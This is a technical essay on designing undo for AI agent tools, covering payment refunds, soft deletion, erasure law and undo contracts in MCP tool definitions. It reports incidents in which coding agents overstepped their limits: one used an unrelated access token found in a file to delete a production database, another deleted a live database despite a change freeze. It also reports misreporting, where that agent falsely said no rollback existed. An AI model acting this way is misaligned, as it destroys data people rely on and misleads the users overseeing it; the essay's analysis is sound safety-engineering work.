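US Core, HL7's guide to using FHIR in the United States, is stricter about deletion. Servers that follow it should not delete records at all and should change their status instead. An earlier version, the *US Core Implementation Guide*, adds that mistaken records should stay searchable. Apps for patients should receive only the record's ID and status, while apps for clinicians may also show its contents and the reason for the change.

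Removing the contents of a mistaken record keeps a patient from reading somebody else's diagnosis, but it can make the correction useless to a system that already holds a copy. Michele (2021) reported such a case in *Immunization entered-in-error*, a developers' forum post on behalf of the health-data company CareEvolution. A hospital's server returned a vaccination record marked as entered in error, with no vaccine code or date, so CareEvolution could not tell whether it was a vaccination it had received earlier and should now remove, or a new record. The record still had an ID, but that helps only a recipient that kept the same ID with its own copy.

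A correction tool should therefore save the original's ID and contents before it blanks anything, and keep a list of the systems that received the original. HL7 states that there are no general rules for what to do after someone flags a record as erroneous, such as whom to notify, so FHIR leaves those decisions to each organization. In the allergy example, changing the status won't replace the weaker antibiotic unless someone also tells the doctor.

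### Voiding or refunding a $100 payment

A card payment has two steps. *Authorization* reserves money on the customer's card, and *capture* collects it. Shops often do both at once but can separate them. In an example from Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method*, a hotel authorizes the full amount before a guest arrives and captures it at check-in.

Suppose the shop's agent charges the wrong customer $100 through Stripe, a payment processor. If the shop hasn't captured the payment, it can cancel, or *void*, the authorization at no cost, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. After capture, the shop has to issue a refund, and Stripe does not return its processing fee.

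Stripe's standard US fee for an online card payment is 2.9% plus 30 cents, according to Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026*, which checked the prices on November 3, 2026. On a $100 payment, the fee is $3.20. The shop receives $96.80, then refunds $100.

| | Customer | Shop | Stripe, banks and card networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize $100, then void | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Capture $100, then refund | −$100 + $100 = $0 | +$96.80 − $100 = −$3.20 | +$3.20 |

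The customer gets a full refund, and the shop loses the $3.20 fee. Stripe doesn't keep all of that fee, and its *Understanding fees for refunded payments* explains that banks and card networks often keep their share when a payment is refunded. On standard pricing, Stripe charges nothing extra to issue a card refund. If the customer had used a foreign card in another currency, the shop would have lost a $5.70 fee instead.

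An agent might instead choose the right customer but the wrong amount, such as authorizing $100 for a $60 order. The shop can capture only $60, which releases the remaining $40 automatically, and pay a $2.04 fee, the same as it would have paid without the mistake. If it captures $100 and refunds $40, it pays $3.20, which is $1.16 more for the same sale.

It is unclear whether Stripe keeps its processing fee when a refund quickly follows a charge. Stripe processes some of these refunds as *reversals*, in which the original charge drops off the customer's statement and no separate credit appears. It says on its refund page that it withholds no fees for reversals, but on its support page that it returns no processing fees for any refund. The shop also learns whether a refund went through as a reversal only after requesting it. A careful designer would therefore list the $3.20 fee as residue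 even for a quick refund.

Voids and refunds also differ in timing and in the records they leave. A void leaves the customer's balance untouched, but the customer could not spend the reserved $100 while the hold lasted. After a refund, the credit takes roughly 5 to 10 business days to appear. In versions of Stripe's interface before March 2025, voiding an authorization marked the payment as refunded and sent a "refunded" notice, so a program that counted refunds would have counted voids too. The version introduced that month shows only a cancellation (Stripe, 2025). A supplier's software update can therefore increase or reduce the residue an inverse leaves.

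A refund may also fail. If the customer has closed the account, the bank can send the money back to Stripe, which may take up to 30 days, and the shop must find another way to repay the customer. In the meantime, the customer is $100 short and the shop is $96.80 better off. With direct debits, a customer who disputes the payment with the bank while the shop is refunding it may receive the money twice. An agent should therefore not report a payment as undone just because Stripe accepted its refund request.

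### Redesigning a tool so that its inverse is exact

A refund leaves some effects of the charge in place because the money has already moved. If the tool only authorizes the payment and the shop's software captures it the next day, the shop can void any mistake it finds before then, and nobody loses money. In general, designers can avoid leftover effects by delaying the part of an action that outsiders will see, or by saving the old state so that the tool can restore it.

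Stripe lets a shop hold most online card payments for up to 7 days before capturing them. The limit is 4 days and 18 hours for a Visa payment that the merchant initiates, and 2 days for in-person payments on other major networks. If the shop doesn't capture in time, the hold expires and the shop doesn't get paid. Stripe is trying out a setting that captures automatically after a chosen delay, such as three days, so the payment goes through even if the shop forgets.

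Some payment methods, such as the Dutch bank-payment system iDEAL, don't support separate capture. Afterpay, which lets customers pay in installments, does, but it collects the first installment at authorization and refunds it if the shop never captures the rest. Voiding an Afterpay payment is therefore not an exact inverse, even though the shop uses the same command as for other methods.

Delaying capture also saves fairly little in fees. If the agent wrongly charges one customer in 200, with $100 payments, refunds cost the shop an average of 1.6 cents per payment. The better reason to delay capture is that the wrong customer doesn't go without $100 for a week or two.

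Gmail's "Undo" button relies on delayed sending. University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail cannot recall a sent message, so it waits a few seconds before sending. According to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, the wait is 5 seconds by default and at most 30, and pressing the button turns the message back into a draft.

A thirty-second hold is long enough for a person who spots a missing attachment just after pressing "Send", but rarely for an unattended agent, whose mistake may come to light only when somebody reads its log. The agent's tool would need a longer hold, perhaps ten minutes for ordinary replies and a day for a mailing to every customer. The hold helps only if a person or a program checks the queue before it ends. It also doesn't suit urgent messages such as login codes, which are useless if they arrive ten minutes late.

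When an agent drafts an email or web page, nothing goes out until a person approves it, however long that takes. Deleting the draft is an exact inverse as far as outsiders are concerned. Sending the email is still as hard to undo as before, and the redesign only moves that step from the agent to a person. Reviewing 200 drafts a day at 30 seconds each takes someone an hour and 40 minutes.

A **soft deletion** hides an object and keeps it for a while, as a computer's trash folder does. Railway, for example, keeps deleted data for 48 hours. Since May 2026, Roboflow, a computer-vision software company, has kept deleted projects in the trash for 30 days, and users can restore them through the website or the API (*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, 2026).

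Restoring a project does not fully undo the deletion if training jobs were running on it. Deletion cancels those jobs, so the user should check whether to start them again. Users can also empty the trash early. An agent that can both delete a project and empty the trash can make its deletion permanent, so it should not have permission to empty the trash. Roboflow lets administrators set delete and restore permissions separately, so the agent, or whoever cleans up after it, also needs permission to restore.

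In versioned storage, every write adds a new version and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. To undo an update, the tool reads the previous version and saves it again as the newest. FHIR servers that keep histories handle deletion similarly, by adding an empty entry marked as deleted, and a later write can restore the record. HL7 does not require servers to keep old versions, so a designer has to check that a server does before relying on them.

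Keeping old versions can make storage expensive. If an agent saves a 20-megabyte file 50 times in an afternoon and the system keeps full copies, the history takes up a gigabyte. Old versions are also a security risk. If the agent pastes a password into a document and then undoes the edit, anyone who can read the history can still find the password.

### Keeping data for undo and erasing it on request

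Soft deletion and versioned storage both keep data that a user may think is gone, which can conflict with a person's right to have their data erased. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people that right on any of six grounds, one being that the organization no longer needs the data. The article makes exceptions, such as when another law requires the organization to keep the data or when the organization needs it for a legal claim, but none for keeping data so that mistakes can be undone.

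*2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) found that organizations had recurring problems deciding how long to keep data and deleting it from backups. The report comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Thirty-two of them examined how organizations handle erasure, and the report draws on answers from 764 organizations. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB is considering guidance on what that means for backups, so designers have no settled number of days to follow.

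If the trash keeps records for 30 days, a record may still be recoverable when the reply to a deletion request is due. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, an organization normally has one month from receiving a request to answer it, with an extension of two months for complex cases. Suppose a shop receives a customer's request on June 1 and its agent moves the customer's record to the trash on June 20. The answer is due by July 1, but staff can still restore the record until July 20, so it would be false to tell the customer on July 1 that the data is gone.

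The shop needs two tools. `delete_customer` would move a record to the trash, to protect against mistakes. `erase_customer` would remove the record along with its old versions, its copy in the trash and anything that other tools saved for undo. This second tool has no inverse by design, so it needs approval before it runs.

Erasure takes more work than calling the storage system's delete command. On the health-data service described in 1upHealth's *Delete Data*, for example, earlier versions of a deleted record remain readable until someone deletes each one. The undo system can also bring erased data back. Suppose the address tool saves a customer's old address in May, the shop erases the customer's record in June, and someone undoes the May change in July. Unless the erasure also covered the saved copy, the undo restores an address the shop had promised to erase. The simplest protection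 is to label every saved copy with the customer's number so the erasure tool can find them all. A shop that restores an old backup has to repeat any erasures made since that backup.

Ledgers and clinical records are a harder case because their correction records preserve mistakes on purpose. A law that requires the shop to keep its invoices may allow it to refuse to erase one, but that doesn't obviously justify keeping another copy in an agent's undo log. Some organizations anonymize data instead of deleting it, but the regulators found some of their techniques ineffective. Replacing a customer's name with a number does little to hide who they are if the record still includes their home address.

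Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping undo data only as long as people are likely to need it. If the shop's staff find nearly all wrong addresses within a week, keeping the old addresses for a month adds three weeks of privacy risk and prevents very few additional misdeliveries.

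## Why undo has to be specified with the tool

A tool can restore an old address only if something saved that address before the agent changed it. The person who builds the tool is usually better placed to plan for undo than a company that relies on nightly backups or hopes the agent will work out a repair afterwards. The tool's code runs at the moment of the change, and its builder can find out what else the change affects.

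### Saving the old state before the action

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the timing problem with `DROP DATABASE foo`, a command that deletes a database called foo and everything in it. Once it has run, the server no longer holds foo's tables or rows, so even a perfect model could not write a command that brings them back. In CoAgent, their system for running several agents at once, every tool that changes something therefore has three parts:

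- `prepare` runs immediately before the action and saves whatever the inverse will need. For `DROP DATABASE foo`, it copies the structure of the tables and all their rows.
- `exec` carries out the action.
- `reverse` is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state. The system can run it at any time without consulting the model.

The builder has to write `prepare` and `reverse` together, because `reverse` can use only what `prepare` saved. A tool should not run `exec` if `prepare` fails, for example because the disk fills up halfway through the database copy.

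CoAgent deletes the saved copy when the agent's session commits, because under its rules nobody undoes committed work. This suits a system that resolves conflicts between agents running at the same time. But the online shop's staff may not discover a wrong address until the next day, so the shop's tool would have to keep its copy longer.

Some tools have no `reverse`, and the builder tags them "unrecoverable". Lyu and colleagues give sending outside email and making a payment as examples. A refund would often count as a compensating inverse for a payment, but CoAgent requires a script that restores the state from before the call.

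Conventional scripts can use the same method. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of PwC recommends scripts over agents for critical tasks such as updating a database. One reason is that a script can write an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

### Effects that the arguments don't show

A tool call can change much more than its arguments indicate. For example, `kubectl apply` sends a new configuration to Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. Kubernetes then keeps adjusting the servers until they match the configuration, which may involve starting some programs and stopping others. Software can't determine these effects from the command alone, so Lyu and colleagues require whoever registers a tool to declare what it reads and writes.

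An agent has the same difficulty. Suppose the shop has a tool called `cancel_order`, described only as "Cancels an order", which also returns the goods to stock, emails the customer and starts a refund. An agent that cancels the wrong order might try to fix this by creating a new one. The customer would then have an order, a cancellation email and a refund, and the shop would send out goods nobody had paid for.

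The developer who wrote `cancel_order` knows about the refund or can look it up in the code. Anyone else with the code and enough time could find it too. A developer whose tool calls another company's service may not know everything that service does. But the developer is the only person certain to have worked on the tool before an agent first calls it.

### A deletion with two different undo windows

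Callers also need to know before they act whether they can undo the action. PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses, learned this from the deletion mentioned earlier at the hosting company Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes an incident involving the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that Railway attaches to a service.

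To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent used it to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume turned out to contain the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using.

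The request named only the volume, but it removed the backups too, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars that the rental companies had no record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

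The deleted data could be recovered. Early coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, reported that the deletion had wiped out months of data and all the backups. The site's follow-up, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), quotes Crane's April 27 announcement that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, according to Abdelwahab, and the API's deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. TechRound reports that, according to Railway's founder, recovery took about 30 minutes once engineers started on it.

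Deletions through Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour undo described earlier, and Railway emailed customers a link to restore the volume. But the company had not connected this undo to the API that the agent used.

Railway had documented this difference. On April 13, in *Postgress volume lost*, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) asked for help after using the same API command to delete the wrong one of two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that the deletion is permanent.

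A warning like this can stop a caller who doesn't realize that the deletion is permanent. It wouldn't have helped this customer, who meant to delete a volume but picked the wrong one. It didn't help PocketOS either. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't read Railway's documentation. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but an agent can call an API without reading the documentation.

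Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that the company had extended the window to the API. Railway now also delays deleting the backups. The window protects every caller, including a person who picks the wrong volume, and adding it required no change to any model.

Other Railway customers may not get the recovery that PocketOS got. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asked for a deleted database back, and Railway replied automatically that it does not restore data deleted by users. In May, docrocket-mad (2026) cited the PocketOS case in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same help. This time, a database command had destroyed the tables but left the volume intact. A reply on Railway's forum explained that the safeguards cover deleted volumes and can't reverse individual database commands. An undo designed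 for one tool may therefore fail to recover the same data when a different tool destroys it.

### An undo that the agent said did not exist

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to freeze all changes, according to Fortune (2025).

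Lemkin asked the agent about restoring the database. It replied that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data*, 2025). Replit's documentation already described a rollback that includes database changes (The Stack, 2025). A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated the answer, and that the company had fixed this by having the agent search the documentation.

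A user who believed what the agent said might have re-entered over a thousand records by hand. Searching the documentation helps, but the agent has to do it at the right moment and find the right page. Putting the undo information in the tool's definition and result would be more reliable. If the deletion had returned the ID of the last checkpoint and the name of the command that restores it, the model would have had the answer in its context.

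MCP's standard hints can't carry this information. They have no place for an inverse and, as Waghmare and Sufi note, don't directly specify who has authority to restore the old state, what compensation costs or how long recovery remains possible. Railway's `volumeDelete` could have had the same "destructive" hint before and after the company added the 48-hour window.

### When snapshots are enough

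Unlike writing an inverse for each tool, restoring a snapshot doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do, which is a big advantage. If a coding agent runs an unfamiliar script that changes 300 files, the snapshot covers all of them. Snapshots can also be fast. *DeltaBox* saves and restores a sandbox's files and running programs in milliseconds, whereas copying a directory takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. For an agent that works entirely inside a sandbox, snapshots are probably better than individual inverses.

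Companies can use snapshots outside sandboxes too. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that takes snapshots of files, databases, configurations and code so customers can reverse an agent's changes. But Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

Computer scientists call this limit the *output commit problem*. *ACRFence* (2026) found that restoring an LLM agent can also cause duplicate requests to go undetected. A conventional program repeats the same request after a restore, so the receiving service can recognize it as a duplicate. The LLM agents in the paper's experiments made different requests, which got past the duplicate checks. An agent restored to just before it paid an invoice could therefore pay it again.

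Snapshots also undo too much when other people are working on the same data. Replit's rollback discards everything since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. That may be acceptable for one person's project, but a shop can't reset its whole order database to correct one address.

### When the model can repair its own mistake

Agents often notice and fix their own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without outside help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. When they visibly recognized an error, they usually recovered within two steps. On web tasks, they recovered from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%).

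There is a good case for letting an agent try to undo its own mistake, especially when the old value is still in its context. An agent that looked up a customer's record before changing the address can write the old address back. The tool's builder doesn't have to anticipate the mistake, and newer models will probably be better at correcting it.

By the same figures, 45% of the desktop errors and 67% of the web errors remained. A better model would leave fewer errors, but it couldn't reconstruct a deleted database without a copy. Improvised repairs are also actions, so they can go wrong too. PocketOS's agent was improvising one when it deleted the volume.

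### When software can derive the inverse

People may not need to write inverses by hand. *EvoUndo* (2026) studies agents that modify their own harnesses. It found that LLMs can reliably write recovery programs that work from a range of starting states if the language for describing the recovery fits the structure of the state. Kang and colleagues instead derive inverses from an ontology, a formal description of how types of things and actions relate.

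These methods could save builders a lot of work, but they depend on an accurate account of what the tool changes. If the account of `cancel_order` includes only the cancellation, a program has no basis for reversing the refund. *EvoUndo* also ran its experiments in isolated sandboxes, where software can inspect the state directly, but a payment company won't give an agent that kind of access to its database.

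Undo can be derived automatically and still be specified with the tool. The builder can have a model draft the inverse, then test it and publish it with the tool before any agent calls it. The timing argument only rules out leaving all of this until after a mistake.

### When permissions and approval are enough

An agent that can't delete volumes doesn't need a way to undelete them. Narrow permissions are also the only real protection against effects with no inverse, such as sending salaries to the wrong person. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

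Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why PocketOS did not have such a token. Crane says all of Railway's tokens carried full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens, down to a single project, but didn't make the choice obvious when a user created a token. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Crane has admitted it was a mistake to keep a production key on a company computer.

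Permissions can't prevent mistakes in work that the agent is supposed to do. The shop's agent needs permission to change addresses, which also lets it change the wrong one. Approval can catch some of these errors, but only if the approver notices them. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on April 13 had already decided which one to delete, and might well have confirmed the choice if asked.

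Approval also takes people's time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that a simple rule based on reading and writing would have required approval 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run. At 200 runs a day, reviewers would have to answer more than 300 requests. If some of those actions had reliable inverses, a company could allow them without approval and give its reviewers more time for the rest.

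### Will builders do the work?

A company with hundreds of API functions has reason to object, because for each one its developers would have to save old states, write and test an inverse, and keep it working when the service changes. Lyu and colleagues concede that the work of rewriting every action by hand in their three-part form would outweigh their system's benefits.

One solution is to have another agent, the ToolSmith, build the tools. It can inspect the target system but not change it. Over 71 maintenance tasks in a test Kubernetes cluster, the ToolSmith started with no tools and built 25. Twelve of them changed something, and each of those had a `reverse` that could run. Half of the tools were built by the end of the first 13 tasks, since later tasks could mostly reuse existing ones.

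The agents using these tools completed 63 of the 71 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent using an ordinary command line. The total cost was $0.64, including $0.22 for the ToolSmith, compared with $0.75 for the command-line agent. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the tools guiding the agent towards likely faults, so it shouldn't be credited to undo. An undo script may not restore everything even if it runs, and Kubernetes is a favourable case because saving and reapplying an old configuration is easy. Still, the experiment is good evidence that writing inverses need not be expensive.

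Adding undo to a tool can be quick when another interface already has it. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour undo window, so the company was able to extend it to the API within days of the PocketOS deletion. The added expense is two days of storage for each deleted volume.

A more serious objection is that developers can't foresee what will happen after a tool is called. The developer of `update_customer_address` may not know that another team's program prints labels from the same table. *NaSh* (2025) proposes a partial solution in which each service's developer would write an undo routine alongside every function. Each call would return an *undo context*, which contains the limits on undoing the call and the information needed to start the undo. A service that calls other services would combine their undo contexts with its own.

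Suppose an agent books a trip through a travel service, which books a flight and a hotel. The airline allows cancellation until noon on Thursday and the hotel until 6 p.m. on Friday. The travel service would return the earlier deadline, noon on Thursday, because after that it can no longer undo the whole trip. The travel service's developer needs to know only about the services it calls directly, since each of those reports on the services it uses.

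The proposal is untested and requires every service in the chain to take part. It also misses programs that read the data later, outside the call, such as the one that prints the shop's labels. The builder can't promise to undo those effects, but can state that the inverse restores the address column and does not recall parcels. A caller who knows that limit can check with the warehouse, which most callers can't do now.

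Researchers have not done much of this work either. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, rollback was the rarest of ten things that agents might do with stored information. Of 435 works, 27 offered it in any form, while 269 covered retrieving information and 200 covered writing it.

The exact number is also uncertain. Two people independently classified 236 of the works. At least one of them marked 19 as offering rollback, but they agreed on only 11 of those. Even if the true count were three times as high, it would be under a fifth of the total. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or what resources it uses.

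## What a tool's contract should say about undo

A tool's *contract* is everything its developers promise its callers, including its inputs, outputs, effects and failures. If the shop's developers write a good inverse for `update_customer_address` but leave it out of the contract, the agent has no reliable way to find the inverse.

Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a record of how to recover from an action identify the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which it works. The table adds several more fields, each guarding against a particular failure.

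| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Undo class, and the observables it covers | The agent treats a permanent deletion as one it can take back |
| Name of the inverse tool | The agent tells the user that no undo exists, as Replit's did, or improvises a repair |
| Where the inverse's arguments come from | The agent searches for the record it changed and picks a similar one |
| State captured | The undo brings back a customer's record without its orders |
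| Undo window | Staff put off fixing a mistake until after the trash has emptied |
| Authority needed | The agent relies on an undo that only an administrator can run |
| Cost and residue | The shop expects a free refund and loses $3.20 |
| Conditions for a valid undo | A developer undoes a Git merge with a soft reset, and the history loses the merge |
| Effect of repeated calls | A retry after a lost connection refunds the customer twice |
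| How to confirm the restoration | The agent reports a refund as complete when Stripe has only accepted the request |

Few tools need every field. A read-only tool needs only the class, and an irreversible tool needs the class and a plain statement of what it destroys.

### Arguments, authority and retries

To undo an address change, the shop needs the customer's number from the original call, the old address from the saved copy, and the record's version number from the call's result. If the contract lists these sources, ordinary code can build the undo call without calling the model.

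Alternatively, the tool can store all this information itself and return an *undo handle*, a short string that identifies the saved data. The old address then never has to pass through the model's context, where the model might miscopy it. This fits MCP, whose July 2026 revision removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to connect one call to a later one now returns a handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument.

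The authority field matters because an MCP server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions allow. An agent that can delete customers but not restore them might receive a contract that names `restore_customer` and a tool list that omits it. The client can catch this before the agent starts work by checking that every inverse named in a contract is on the list.

Handles create the opposite risk, that someone without permission will use one. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, servers should check the caller's authorization every time they receive a handle. Otherwise, anyone who found an undo handle in a log could restore the record.

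When a client retries a deletion that already succeeded, the tool should return the original handle. Suppose the connection drops after the shop's server has deleted a customer but before the result arrives. Under the July revision, the client can't resume the broken response and has to send the request again with a new ID. By then the record is already in the trash, so if the tool replies "no such customer", the agent has no handle for undoing the deletion.

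Other tools do more damage when a client repeats a call. Lyu and colleagues point out that repeating an overwrite or a deletion is harmless, but two requests to create an entry create two entries. A repeated refund would likewise pay out twice, so a refund tool needs a way to recognize a retry, such as a reference number that the client reuses.

### A contract for deleting a customer

Suppose the shop's `delete_customer` tool can either move a record to the trash or erase it, depending on an argument called `permanent`. Moving a record to the trash also cancels any emails the shop has scheduled for that customer. This is the contract for that case:

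```yaml
tool: delete_customer
arguments:
  customer_id: text, required
  permanent: true or false, required

undo:
  applies_when: permanent is false
  class: compensating
  observables: the record's fields, its links to orders,
    its access settings, the customer's scheduled emails
  inverse: restore_customer
  inverse_arguments:
    undo_handle: copy from this call's result
  state_captured: the record, its links and its access settings,
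    saved before anything changes
  if_capture_fails: delete nothing and return an error
  window: 30 days, or until someone erases the customer
  authority: the "restore customers" permission
  cost: none
  residue: cancelled emails stay cancelled; the result lists them
  valid_if: no other customer now uses the same email address
  repeated_calls:
    delete: while the record is in the trash, changes nothing
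      and returns the same handle
    restore: changes nothing and reports that the record is active
  confirm: get_customer returns status "active" and the same
    fingerprint as this call's result
```

The inverse counts as compensating because of the emails. If the shop left them out of the observables, the same inverse would count as exact, and callers would learn less from the contract.

The `valid_if` line covers the case where a customer finds the account missing and opens a new one. Restoring the old record would give the shop two accounts with the same email address, and a login might open either. The restore tool should reject the request and identify the new account so that a person can merge the two.

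On December 1 at 10:00 UTC, a customer asks the shop to delete a duplicate account, number 1024. The agent deletes number 1042 by mistake. The structured part of the result looks like this:

```json
{
  "status": "in_trash",
  "customer_id": "1042",
  "undo_tool": "restore_customer",
  "undo_handle": "undo_7Kq2xV9b",
  "undo_expires_at": "2026-12-31T10:00:00Z",
  "cancelled_emails": ["Birthday discount, December 12"],
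  "fingerprint": "9f3c71"
}
```

The fingerprint is a short code that the server computes from the record's contents. The agent can compare it before and after without reading the customer's details again. If someone notices the mistake in time, the restore call needs only the handle:

```json
{
  "name": "restore_customer",
  "arguments": { "undo_handle": "undo_7Kq2xV9b" }
}
```

The agent then calls `get_customer` to check the status and the fingerprint, and tells the staff about the birthday discount so they can schedule it again.

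If nobody notices until January 4, the same call returns an error:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Cannot restore this customer. The undo window closed on 2026-12-31 at 10:00 UTC. Retrying will not help. Creating a new customer will not bring back the old orders."
  }],
  "structuredContent": {
    "error": "undo_expired",
    "expired_at": "2026-12-31T10:00:00Z"
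  }
}
```

MCP distinguishes errors that a tool reports in its result from errors in the protocol itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist. It recommends that clients pass the tool's own errors to the model, so the error for an expired undo belongs in the tool's result.

Model Context Protocol also recommends that a call with an expired or unknown handle return an error that explains the problem, so that the model can create a new handle. That works for a shopping basket, the specification's example, but an agent can't create a new handle for data that no longer exists. The undo tool should use different errors for expired and unknown handles. An unknown handle may only mean that the model got a character wrong, and an agent that can't distinguish the two cases might tell a customer that recoverable data is gone. To distinguish them, the server has to store old handles and their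 expiry times, but none of the customer's data.

### How one argument changes the class

If the agent sets `permanent` to true, most of the contract disappears:

```yaml
undo:
  applies_when: permanent is true
  class: irreversible
  inverse: none
  state_captured: none
  also_destroys: any copy of this customer already in the trash
```

The two calls differ by one word, so software that checks only the tool's name can't tell which call the agent is about to make. The agent could also turn a recoverable mistake into a permanent one by calling the tool again with the other value. The shop should therefore require a separate permission for permanent deletion. That is easier if permanent deletion has its own tool, like the `erase_customer` tool suggested for erasure requests.

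Waghmare and Sufi's classifier first gives this kind of tool the class of its broadest effect, which here is irreversible. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments. The classifier applies the first rule that matches a call, and a call that matches no rule keeps the original class.

A rule for lowering the class should describe exactly what makes a call safer. For example, it should check that `permanent` is false, rather than that `permanent` is not true, because the second check also accepts a missing value or the text "false", which many programming languages treat as true. The contract also makes `permanent` a required argument, because if callers could leave it out, the class of their call would depend on a default that the shop might later change.

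Waghmare and Sufi give a harder example from databases. A command that begins with SELECT normally just reads rows, but it can call a function that changes them, so the first word doesn't prove that the command is harmless.

In tests of 58 lowering rules for 40 tools, the classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks. Because the expected classes were derived from the same rules, this shows that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are right.

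### What MCP can express

MCP's standard hints are much coarser than this contract. A developer can set each to true or false, and a missing hint takes its default value.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
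| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, such as websites | true |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that change something. The Model Context Protocol's draft schema repeats the warning about untrusted servers. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

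For `delete_customer`, the hints would be false, true, true and false, because the tool changes only the shop's own systems and repeating a deletion has no further effect. The same four values have to describe both moving a customer to the trash and deleting one permanently.

The July 2026 revision lists no changes to the hints, but people have proposed some additions. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a March 2026 discussion of a `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. This would help, but a single true or false couldn't give the inverse's name, deadline or cost.

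It also fits badly with the advice on new hints in the Model Context Protocol's blog, which suggests asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If it is useful only when true, it calls for a contract, which something other than an annotation should enforce. A false promise of undo is worse than none, because someone may allow a deletion believing it can be undone.

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that a client send a `tools/resolve` message with the tool's name and intended arguments before calling the tool. The server would reply with a tool definition for that particular use. Today, a server has to mark a file tool that can both read and delete as destructive, but under this proposal it could mark the tool as read-only when the agent only wants to read. The ordinary definition would still describe the worst case, for clients that skip this step.

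Since the reply is a whole tool definition, it could in principle include a different undo contract for each value of `permanent`. But one reviewer pointed out that the new definition might also describe different arguments from those the client has just sent.

This proposal is a draft in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which sets up a group to study the hints. The charter's agenda lists four draft proposals, but `reversibleHint` isn't one of them. The group is also considering whether a tool's results should have annotations. Result annotations would suit undo well, because nobody knows a handle or its exact expiry time until the call has run.

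In the meantime, a developer can put an undo contract in `_meta`, a field of the tool definition for custom information, under a name such as `com.example/undo`. Standard clients will ignore the contract, but this approach works when the same organization runs both the server and the client, as the shop does. It also lets developers try out a format before proposing it as a standard.

### Comparing the hints with a registry

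Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the hints leave out. They wrote a mapping, for use with trusted servers, that assigns each tool to one of their classes based on its hints. A read-only tool is R0, and any other open-world tool is R4. The remaining tools are R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination of hints produces R2, the class for compensating inverses.

They then compared the mapping's classifications with their registry for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. Each row below shows how the mapping classified the tools in one registry class.

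| Class in the registry | R0 from hints | R1 from hints | R3 from hints | R4 from hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 280 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| R1, restorable | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| R2, compensable | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| R3, hard to recover | 0 | 4 | 3 | 32 |
| R4, irreversible | 10 | 4 | 11 | 73 |

The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The class based on the hints was more pessimistic for 85 of them and more optimistic for 33. Most of the matches were read-only tools. Among the 178 tools listed in the registry as able to change something, the classes matched for only 83 (47%).

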